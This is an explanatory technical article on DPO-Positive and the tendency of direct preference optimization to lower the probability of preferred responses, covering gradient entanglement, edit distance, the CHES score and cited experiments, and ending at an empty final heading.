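# DPO-Positive: penalising a preferred response only when its probability falls below the reference model

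## How preference training can lower the probability of the preferred response

DPO-Positive (DPOP) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. It is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that can, as a side effect, make the model less likely to produce the better answer than it was before training. DPO-Positive adds a penalty inside the DPO loss. The penalty is zero as long as the model in training assigns the better answer at least as much probability as the original model did, and it grows as the probability drops below that level. Pal and colleagues at Abacus.AI proposed the method in February 2024, together with a family of models named Smaug.

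### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a response y of n tokens to a prompt x,

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

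where π stands for the model and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens. Every term is zero or negative, so long responses have large negative totals. A response of 125 tokens, each with a probability of about 13.5%, comes to −250. A drop of 1 in the total divides the probability of the response by about 2.7.

Each item of preference data contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, as ranked by human raters or another model. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the rankings and then trains the language model to earn high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss. It trains one copy of the model, the policy π_θ, with parameters θ, and keeps a frozen copy of the starting point as the reference model, π_ref. The starting point is usually a model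 that has already had supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

The loss compares the two copies on each response through a log-ratio:

a = log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁺ | x)

b = log π_θ(y⁻ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)

A negative a means that the preferred response has lost probability since training began, and a negative b means the same for the rejected response. The DPO loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β(a − b)),

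where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity β(a − b) is the margin, and β is a positive constant that scales the log-ratios; a code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 0.1 as its default. At the start the two copies are identical, so a = b = 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. It falls towards zero as the margin grows and never quite gets there, so some pressure for a larger margin always remains.

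The difference a − b comes from DPO's derivation. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) for some hidden reward r. They then take the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the reference model. For that policy, the reward of a response equals β times its log-ratio plus a term β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. This cancellation lets DPO train with little compute, but it also leaves a loss that depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on the level of either.

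### One loss value, several outcomes

Let a and b be the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses relative to the reference model, and consider three policies with β = 0.1. The first raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts (a = 15, b = −15). The second leaves the preferred response unchanged and lowers the rejected one (a = 0, b = −30). The third lowers both (a = −20, b = −50). In every case a − b is 30, so the margin is 3 and the loss is about 0.049. Yet the third policy makes the preferred response roughly 485 million times less likely than the reference model does.

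Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin guarantees only that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The preferred response may still be less probable than the rejected one, and both may have lost probability during training.

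Experiments have produced all of these outcomes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots an ordinary DPO run in which the preferred responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it, as intended. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a run in which the preferred response's probability barely changes. Its loss averages log-probabilities per token and includes an extra term that directly rewards the likelihood of the preferred response. In that run, on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, the preferred response's log-probability per token stayed within 0.08 of its starting value while the rejected one's fell by 14.2, so over 96% of the margin came from lowering the rejected responses. These figures were measured at the reduced numerical precision of the training run, and at higher precision the margin was less than half as large. Although the preferred response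 held steady, the model's accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, dropped by 30 points, for reasons Yuan leaves open.

Researchers often find that the plain DPO loss lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

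### Why the preferred response can fall

This seems odd, because each DPO update includes a term that pushes up the probability of the preferred response. Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π_θ(y⁺ | x) with respect to the parameters θ, which is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the preferred response's probability fastest, and let g⁻ be the same gradient for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues show that one training step moves θ along g⁺ − g⁻, with a positive weight that shrinks as the margin grows. They interpret this as raising the likelihood of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones.

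Both responses share the same parameters, however, and the two pushes interfere. To first order, for plain gradient descent on a single pair, the step changes the three quantities of interest in proportion to the following:

- the preferred log-probability by ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻
- the rejected log-probability by g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²
- the difference between them by ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²

The last expression is never negative, so a small enough step always improves the loss or leaves it unchanged. The first can have either sign. If the two gradients point in much the same direction and the rejected one is longer, then g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖² and the probabilities of both responses fall. *MaPPO* (2025), a paper on another variant of DPO, credits Pal and colleagues, among others, with showing by analysis and experiment that the expected DPO update often lowers the probability of the preferred response. They suspected that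 this happens especially with pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits.

### A measured case

Sasaki and Sato's *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) gives a clear example. They used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. In that dataset, people judged which of two assistant replies was more helpful or less harmful. The figures are log-probabilities of whole responses, averaged over the 100 pairs.

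| Average log-probability | After epoch 1 | After epoch 100 | After epoch 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Rejected response | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Gap between the two | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

Between the first epoch and the last, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61.1 and that of the rejected responses by 178.0. The gap between them widened elevenfold, so training went very well by that measure, even though the typical preferred response became less probable by a factor of about 10²⁶. Sasaki and Sato do not state β for this run. If it was 0.1, the average margin would have grown by about 11.7, enough to bring the loss on a typical pair close to zero.

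A thousand passes over a hundred pairs is far more repetition than a production model would get, and Sasaki and Sato trained their larger models for only three epochs. The averages may also hide pairs whose preferred response gained, and because the table starts after the first epoch, it does not give the exact log-ratios against the reference model. But the fall is not limited to such extreme training. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) used the same family of data and a similarly small model, Pythia-410M, for only five or six epochs, and the preferred responses lost 11.90 while the rejected ones lost 26.35. The fall can also begin later in training. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the preferred response's log-ratio rose early in DPO training, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

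### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. When both responses in a preference pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the pair does not specify which ones.

Preference training can lower the preferred response's probability partly because of how a model computes probabilities. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose training pushes down a token with probability p. A gradient step on the scores lowers that token's score in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. If the rejected token is already very unlikely, nearly all of the increase goes to the most likely tokens. The remaining tokens' scores barely rise, so their probabilities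 fall when the softmax divides by the new, larger sum. Over many steps, this concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely.

In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while that of the rest of the distribution fell by 24.76, about as steeply as that of the rejected responses. They call this the squeezing effect, following Ren and Sutherland's 2025 analysis of the dynamics of DPO. A preferred response can lose probability to text that appears nowhere in the training data if it was not already among the model's most likely outputs, which may well be the case when a person or a different model wrote it. A slight form of the problem appeared even in the run in *Stable Preference Optimization* where the preferred responses gained probability, because the output that was most probable beforehand gained too. Where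 that output is wrong, DPO has reinforced an existing error.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses across the dataset. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

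In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt, which asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement, and both responses in the pair were single tokens. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that became notably more likely were other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the smaller model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes", even though both responses in the training pair expressed disagreement.

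The same thing can happen with full-length answers. To make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts more often, Razin and colleagues had it write two answers to each of a set of such prompts, ranked refusals above compliance, and trained it on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Under the same procedure, Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and the probability moved to harmful answers.

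A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is therefore a sign of possible damage, but does not measure it. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. The GPT-2 Medium figures are compatible with either benign or harmful displacement, since they do not record which responses gained probability. DPO-Positive penalises a fall below the reference model's probability in both cases.

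### Two methods called DPOP

Since June 2026, the acronym DPOP has also referred to a second method. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty on the policy's likelihood for a third response, which the reference model generates by always picking the most probable next token. This penalty applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. DPO-Positive uses only the preferred and rejected responses. It subtracts λ·max(0, −a) inside the margin, where λ is a constant weight, and its penalty applies only when the policy gives the preferred response less probability than the reference model does.

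DPO-Positive and Sun's method are easy to confuse in a table of results because both names describe DPO plus a penalty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of answer quality, Sun reports a length-controlled win rate of 46.35% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with that method, against 41.84% with DPO. Sun's method penalises the reference model's own answer, so this gain is not evidence about DPO-Positive.

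## Why pairs that differ by a few words were blamed

Later papers agree that Pal and colleagues blamed pairs of nearly identical responses, but they describe the harm differently. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a fall in the preferred response's log-probability, while *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a loss of accuracy. These harms are different because a model can lose log-probability on a particular wording and still answer correctly.

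According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues' argument depends on an assumption about how a model predicts the text that follows an error. Yuan and colleagues kept that assumption, worked out the size of the change at each token, and added a condition that applies to any pair.

### Edit distance

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *DCRM* (2025), which studies how differences within preference pairs affect what a model learns from DPO, computes it over tokens. Researchers often divide it by length, so a one-word change counts for less in a long answer than in a short one.

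Suppose a prompt describes seven boxes of eight pens and four loose pens, and asks for the total. The training pair is:

- preferred: 7 × 8 = 56, so 56 + 4 = 60.
- rejected: 7 × 8 = 54, so 56 + 4 = 60.

If every number, sign, word and punctuation mark is one token, each response has 13 tokens. They differ only at the fifth, so the edit distance is 1, or about 0.08 of the length. The rejected answer is a little unnatural, because someone who believed that 7 × 8 = 54 would probably have continued with 54 + 4 = 58, which would raise the edit distance to 3. The easiest way to get a pair this close is to corrupt a correct answer on purpose.

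Edit distance measures only how much the wording of two responses differs. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong, while a complete paraphrase may keep its meaning. Edit distance also doesn't measure how differently a model rates the two responses, since near-copies can be far apart in probability and texts with little wording in common can be about equally probable. *DCRM* therefore uses a second measure, the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two responses.

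### The DPO update, token by token

A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, where each gradient is a sum with one term per token.

Both responses begin with "7 × 8 =" before they differ. These tokens and everything before them are the same, so each token's term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The terms cancel, and DPO provides no training signal for these tokens.

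**At the difference.** The fifth token is "56" in one response and "54" in the other, after the same prefix. When one token's gradient with respect to the model's scores is subtracted from the other's, only two entries survive: +1 for "56" and −1 for "54". The step raises the score of the right number, lowers the score of the wrong one, and leaves the rest of the vocabulary alone. With p for a token's probability, the log-probability of "56" changes to first order by 1 − p(56) + p(54), multiplied by the step size, and this is never negative. (The theorem in the main text of Yuan and colleagues has the two probabilities the wrong way round, but their proof has them right.)

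From the sixth token on, the two responses contain the same words again, but after different prefixes. The training step raises the probability of the second "56" after "7 × 8 = 56, so" and lowers it after "7 × 8 = 54, so". The model processes these nearly identical prefixes in much the same way, so what it learns from one largely carries over to the other, and the two changes work against each other.

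The strength of each push on a token's score is 1 − p, so a token that already has a high probability gets only a weak push. Pal and colleagues assume that the model gives each of these later tokens at least as much probability after the preferred prefix as after the rejected one, and gives every alternative token no more. This is reasonable in the pens example, because "7 × 8 = 54" should make the model less likely to predict 56 as the next number. The upward push is then weaker than the downward one, so the net effect is to lower the token's score.

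Some invented numbers make this concrete. For the second "56", let the model's predictions be as follows, with all remaining tokens treated as one:

| Next token | Probability after the correct prefix | Probability after the wrong prefix | Net push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| 54 | 0.01 | 0.50 | +0.49 |
| anything else | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

The net push on "56" is 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. If both contexts receive this push, the log-probability of "56" falls by about 0.035 times the step size after the correct prefix and by about 0.58 times the step size after the wrong one. The margin improves even though the preferred response loses probability at this token. The same step also raises the score of "54" at this token, the eighth, although the update was meant to lower it at the fifth.

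The change in the whole response is the sum of no change at the start, a gain where the two responses differ, and losses afterwards. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the preferred response's probability falls further as the shared ending gets longer. But their formula gives only the sign of each later change, not its size, and many of the changes may be tiny. The plus sign, the 4 and the full stop are probably almost as predictable after one prefix as after the other, so they would lose almost nothing. If the model gives "56" a probability of 0.90 at the fifth token and "54" a probability of 0.05, the gain there is 0.15, about four times the loss at the second "56". In this short answer, the preferred response's probability may well rise at first.

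Over a long training run, the later tokens can lose more log-probability than the differing token gains, because that gain is limited. A token with a probability of 0.90 has a log-probability of −0.105, so it can gain at most 0.105, while the log-probabilities of the later tokens can keep falling. If the model already gives the right number a high probability, even a small drop across the rest of the response can therefore outweigh anything gained on the number.

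### What the token-by-token account leaves out

The calculation uses a separate set of scores for each position. In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so an update that changes the fifth token's probability also changes the probabilities of the other twelve. The cancellation at the start of the responses means that DPO does not act on those tokens directly, but their probabilities can still change through the shared parameters.

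Yuan and colleagues examine this for responses that differ only at the last token, so no shared text follows the difference. They freeze everything except the model's final layer and assume that its prediction for the last token is spread evenly over some number of candidates. Training then raises the last token's probability in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one, as intended. The probability of the whole preferred response may still fall, because the update at the last token also affects the shared opening. They expect this to be more likely when the opening is long.

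Under the same assumptions, training on a pair of single-token responses always raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. This is hard to reconcile with the single-token experiment of Razin and colleagues, in which "Yes" was the preferred response but lost nearly all its probability. The theorem does not strictly apply to that experiment, since the model began almost certain of "Yes", but the result shows that shared wording cannot be the only cause of such drops.

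### A test with longer and longer endings

To check the account, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on short statements labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The preferred response gave the true label and the rejected response gave the opposite one. They phrased the responses in four ways:

- the label alone ("Positive.")
- the label with a short ending ("Positive sentiment.")
- the label with a long ending ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement.")
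- the label in the middle of a sentence, with shared words on both sides

The log-probability of the preferred response rose only when the response was the label alone. It fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one, as the account predicts. The cosine between the two gradients, which measures how closely their directions match, soon turned negative for the label alone and stayed negative. It was positive with the short ending and larger with the long one. In an example of the fourth phrasing, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for identical words pointed the same way, some with a cosine close to 1.

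Whichever phrasing a pair uses, its two responses differ only in the label. The raw edit distance is therefore the same for every phrasing and cannot explain why one gained and the others lost. The phrasings differed in how much shared text followed the label. Normalised edit distance, which is divided by length, falls as this ending grows, so it fits the results better, but it would be the same whether the shared words came before or after the label. Those two cases are quite different in the token-by-token account.

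### The general condition

The argument about shared words is a special case of the earlier condition on the gradients, that the preferred response loses probability when the inner product g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Dividing both sides by ‖g⁺‖‖g⁻‖ shows that this happens when the cosine between the gradients is greater than ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖. Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for the way each response's change in probability depends on the other's gradient.

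Take a preferred gradient of length 1, a rejected gradient of length 1.3 and a cosine of 0.9. The inner product is 1 × 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. The preferred log-probability changes by 1 − 1.17 = −0.17 and the rejected one by 1.17 − 1.69 = −0.52, in units of the step size. Both responses fall, and the difference between them still grows by 0.35. Small changes to the inputs give other outcomes:

| Length of g⁺ | Length of g⁻ | Cosine | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
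|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | +0.09 | −0.78 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.52 | +0.17 |

With a cosine of 0.7, DPO works as intended. If the lengths of the two gradients are swapped, both responses become more probable, which is unwelcome when the aim is to suppress a harmful answer. If the lengths are equal, the preferred response's probability cannot fall, because a cosine is never greater than 1. Similar responses are therefore not enough to cause a fall, since the rejected response's gradient must also be longer than the preferred one's. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is.

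The token-by-token account suggests why. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), who introduced *GAW-PO*, a method for reweighting the tokens of rejected responses, point out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores has total size 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so less expected tokens have longer gradients. Shared wording aligns the gradients of the two responses. If the shared words are harder to predict after an error, as Pal and colleagues assumed, they contribute more to the rejected response's gradient and make it longer than the preferred one's.

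Two answers with hardly a phrase in common can also satisfy the condition if training on one moves the parameters in much the same direction as training on the other. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on ordinary pairs of summaries, the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability in each model.

The condition is also only approximate in practice. It describes one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas real training averages over batches and usually rescales the steps. In the GPT-2 test, the theory ranked the phrasings correctly but got the threshold wrong. The preferred response's probability fell with both the short and the long ending, although the gradients did not meet the condition for either. Yuan and colleagues think the first-order approximation may be too loose.

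Dutulescu and colleagues apply the same idea to single tokens. For each token of the rejected response, they compute the inner product of its gradient with that of the preferred response, and with the average gradient over all preferred responses in the dataset. A large positive value means that penalising the token would work against the preferred behaviour, so they weaken the penalty there. Their motivating example is again arithmetic, where plain DPO penalises every token of a wrong solution, including the correct calculations. On about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs, their method beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks. This is only weak support for the account, because their formula keeps every weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. It therefore weakens the push against the whole rejected response, and some of the gain may come from that alone.

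### Records that differ by one label

Near-identical pairs arise naturally when a model has to produce structured output. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to read scientific text or patient-clinician messages and return records in JSON, a format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. The preferred response is the correct set of records. They create most of the rejected responses by making one change to it: swapping a label for one the model tends to confuse with it, deleting a record, inserting a false one, or redirecting a link between records.

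Their derivation starts from the same cancellation before the first difference. It follows that if the fine-tuned model gives low probability to some tokens in the shared opening, DPO provides no direct signal to raise it. After the first difference, even an identical bracket follows a different prefix in each response, so its two terms need not cancel. Fodeh and colleagues split the remaining gradient into a part from critical tokens, which carry the labels, evidence and links, and a part from punctuation and field names. They argue that the second part makes up much of the update because it has many more tokens, and they call this gradient dilution. Critical tokens make up on average 20.0% of the correct responses in their clinical dataset and 13.4% in the scientific one.

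Those percentages count tokens, however, which is a poor measure of gradient size. A closing bracket that the model predicts with a probability of 0.999 after either prefix has a gradient close to zero, and a hundred such brackets may affect the update less than one label it is unsure of. The paper's plots of the gradient during training are better evidence. They show that a visible share of the update in DPO and several of its variants goes to punctuation and field names.

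The second problem is called preferred-token erosion. DPO's margin combines the changes at all tokens, so it can grow even when a preferred token loses probability, provided the other changes outweigh the loss. Suppose the token for a correct label loses 0.5 in log-probability, the rest of the preferred response gains 0.6, and the rejected response loses 1.0. The margin grows by 1.1 and the preferred response as a whole becomes slightly more probable, but the model is now about 40% less likely to write the correct label at that position. Erosion can therefore occur without likelihood displacement, which is a fall in the probability of the whole preferred response.

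We know from the erosion argument that DPO allows such losses, but not where they will occur. Fodeh and colleagues worry most about rare labels, because the model is often least confident about those tokens. Under the formulas of Yuan and colleagues, however, a label that is the first difference between the two responses gains probability, and the shared text after it loses probability. Both groups could be right about the same record if a rare label comes after the first difference and is part of the shared text.

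### How much of the gap lies at the edits

All of this depends on how differently a model treats the same words after two slightly different prefixes. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, October 2026) reports measurements that bear on this. Qwen3-8B was trained on 122 school-level maths problems, each of which it had previously failed in all 16 attempts. It kept attempting them during training, and another model corrected its wrong attempts with the smallest edit that worked. The correction became the preferred response and the model's own attempt the rejected one. Even these smallest edits inserted 160 tokens and deleted 116 on average, so the two responses in a pair differed much more than the two answers about pens. In two further runs, the corrections changed three to four times as much.

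At each logged step, they subtracted the attempt's log-probability from the correction's, using the model as it was at that step. This is the gap between two texts at one moment, not a change over the course of training. The edited tokens alone accounted for 94–95% of this gap. The tokens before the first edit contribute nothing, so the remaining 5–6% comes from shared tokens after an edit.

This suggests that the model predicts most of the shared text about equally well after either prefix, which would leave the competing pushes nearly balanced. But the gap is large, so even a small share of it matters. For the smallest edits, the median gap was 86, so the shared tokens account for roughly 4 or 5 units of log-probability, or a factor of about 70 or more in probability.

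The direction of the gap is harder to reconcile with the original argument. The corrections were less probable than the attempts, and the edited tokens account for slightly less than the whole difference. The shared tokens presumably account for the rest, which would mean that, taken together, they were less probable after the correction than after the model's own mistake. Pal and colleagues assumed the reverse. The reason may be that the model wrote the attempt itself, so the later text fits the mistake. If the assumption fails this way at every shared token, the formula of Yuan and colleagues changes sign, and the later tokens of the preferred response become more probable. The total could hide individual tokens that differ in either direction, so this is only an indication. It suggests that pairs made by planting an error in a correct answer may behave differently in training from pairs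 made by repairing an error in a wrong one, even at the same edit distance.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared DPO on the edited tokens alone with DPO on full responses. If the shared tokens did much harm, leaving them out of the loss should have helped. Accuracy on the 122 hard problems was 44.0% with the edited tokens alone and 47.0% with full responses, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Training on the edited tokens alone did better only when the loss also included a term that trained the model on its own correct answers (60.1% against 55.2%). This evidence is indirect because these figures are accuracies, not log-probabilities of the preferred response. The shared tokens' probabilities can also still fall when those tokens are left out of the loss, because training on the edited tokens changes the parameters that predict them.

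## Whether edit distance predicts the fall

If near-identical wording causes the preferred response to lose probability, then in an ordinary dataset the preferred responses in the pairs with the smallest edit distance should lose the most. Razin and colleagues checked this in October 2024 and found no such pattern. Edit distance is therefore a poor predictor of the loss for preference data in general. Their test is only weak evidence about whether edit distance matters for pairs that someone has deliberately made almost identical.

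### Five slices of a dataset

Razin and colleagues took preference pairs from two standard collections. They drew 5,000 at random from UltraFeedback, in which several language models answer each prompt and another model rates the answers. They took about 9,700 more from the part of AlpacaFarm in which people ranked the answers.

They ranked the pairs by normalised edit distance and took 512 pairs around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles, so the extreme subsets held the most and least similar pairs. They then trained a separate copy of each model (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on each subset using DPO with β = 0.1, and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. They repeated each run three times.

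In almost every subset ranked by edit distance, the preferred responses gained log-probability on average, and the few declines were small. Another simple measure, the inner product between the model's internal vectors at the end of each response, predicted declines no better.

When Razin and colleagues instead ranked the same data by their own measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, the order of the five subsets matched the size of the fall exactly. Preferred responses gained probability in the subsets with low scores and lost a great deal in those with high scores. So the data did contain pairs that cause a fall, but sorting by edit distance had scattered them across the subsets. They found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm and with IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss aims for a fixed margin.

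These runs were very short, since one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32 is only 16 updates. When *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for four epochs, the probabilities of all ten preferred responses it tracked fell steadily. In *ACPO*, the preferred response's probability rose at first and declined only after a thousand steps. The percentile test therefore identifies the pairs whose preferred responses become less probable early in training, and edit distance could still be related to how far those probabilities fall in a long run.

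### What the CHES score measures

Before a language model predicts a token, it condenses the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, its unembedding, and the inner product of the two vectors gives that token's score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

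CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

The first term is large when the two sums are long and point in similar directions. The second subtracts the value the first term would have if both sums came from the preferred response. The higher the result, the more likely training on the pair is to lower the preferred response's probability.

This score has the same form as the general condition for a fall, g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² > 0, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The resemblance comes from the final layer, which holds the unembeddings. The gradient there for one token combines the hidden embedding with the prediction error, which is a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, minus the vector of predicted probabilities. The inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the hidden embeddings multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends only on the two prediction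 errors. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of these coefficients were positive, and they set them all to 1. The score therefore needs only one forward pass over the data and no gradients.

The simplification has an odd consequence for near-copies. The formula can also be written as S⁺·(S⁻ − S⁺), and if the two responses are almost the same, S⁻ − S⁺ is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the average hidden embedding of every response has length 1:

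| Pair | Tokens in preferred | Tokens in rejected | Cosine between averages | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response longer | 100 | 200 | 0.80 | +6,000 | −0.20 |
| Near-copies | 100 | 100 | 0.99 | −100 | −0.01 |
| Preferred response longer | 200 | 100 | 0.80 | −24,000 | −0.20 |

The near-copies fall in the middle of the CHES ranking, and the pair with the long rejected response scores highest. Razin and colleagues also found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, while the preferred response was often longer in low-scoring pairs. They attribute this to nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings being positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so every extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two tutorials on braiding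 hair, with 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the rejected one. One of the top ten for Llama-3-8B consists of two solutions to a word problem about birdhouses, with 210 and 425 tokens, and neither pair is close in wording.

A plain difference in length might therefore have predicted the fall quite well. Razin and colleagues did not include it in the comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the score's success came from length rather than similarity. They did define a length-normalised version of the score, which replaces the sums with averages, and used it to filter data in their refusal experiment. In the example above, that version ranks the near-copies first, much as Pal and colleagues would have expected.

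Because the CHES score sets every coefficient to 1, it also treats the one token where near-copies differ like any other. In the pens example, with a probability of 0.90 for "56" and 0.05 for "54", the true coefficient between these two tokens is about −0.14. The negative sign means that the right number gains probability there. The score does not capture this gain, so it is not well suited to predicting which near-copies will fall in probability.

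### Falls without any shared text

Razin and colleagues drew the prompts for their single-token experiments from a dataset of 1,000 statements about whether ends justify means. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt at a time and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

The preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 of probability. These figures are easy to misread, because they give the largest drop between any two steps of training, averaged over the runs. The higher number in each case is a peak along the way. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", for example, "Yes" gained 0.53 in the first five steps, so its probability cannot have started above about 0.47. It collapsed only after climbing to 0.99. The last column below compares the start with step 100:

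| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest drop | Net change at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | among the top three gainers in only one of eight runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not among the top three gainers |
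| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

In four of the six cases, the preferred token ended well above its starting probability. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four do not count as displaced at step 100. Some of the drops were also temporary. In a version without the initial fine-tuning, the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to about zero while " certain" took over, but "Sure" had recovered almost completely by step 100.

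The token-by-token account cannot explain the drops, because single-token answers have no ending to share. A pair of such answers has a normalised edit distance of 1, the highest possible value. The setup also rules out several other explanations, because the drops occurred with one training example, with a model of 8 billion parameters, and both with and without initial fine-tuning.

Razin and colleagues explain these falls through the hidden embedding. A DPO step changes the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens, W⁺ and W⁻, and moves the prompt's hidden embedding along W⁺ − W⁻. The change to the unembeddings can only raise the preferred token's probability, for the same reason that "56" gains at the first difference in the pens example. The fall must therefore come from the movement of the hidden embedding, which raises the score of every token whose unembedding points along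 W⁺ − W⁻. Some of those tokens may gain more than the preferred one.

This is more likely when the two tokens are alike, because the subtraction cancels whatever their unembeddings have in common. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the component of W⁺ − W⁻ along the vector for "No" has length 0.16, and the perpendicular component has length 3.14. The perpendicular component was larger in all six cases. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" may therefore push it in a direction that has little to do with saying no, and the probability of "Yes" can rise.

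Yuan and colleagues proved that training on single-token pairs always raises the probability of the preferred response when only the final layer can change. Razin and colleagues reach the same conclusion under that restriction, so the two analyses don't conflict. The result also limits how much of the fall the squeezing effect can explain, because in this restricted setting the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs it.

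### How much of the original argument survives

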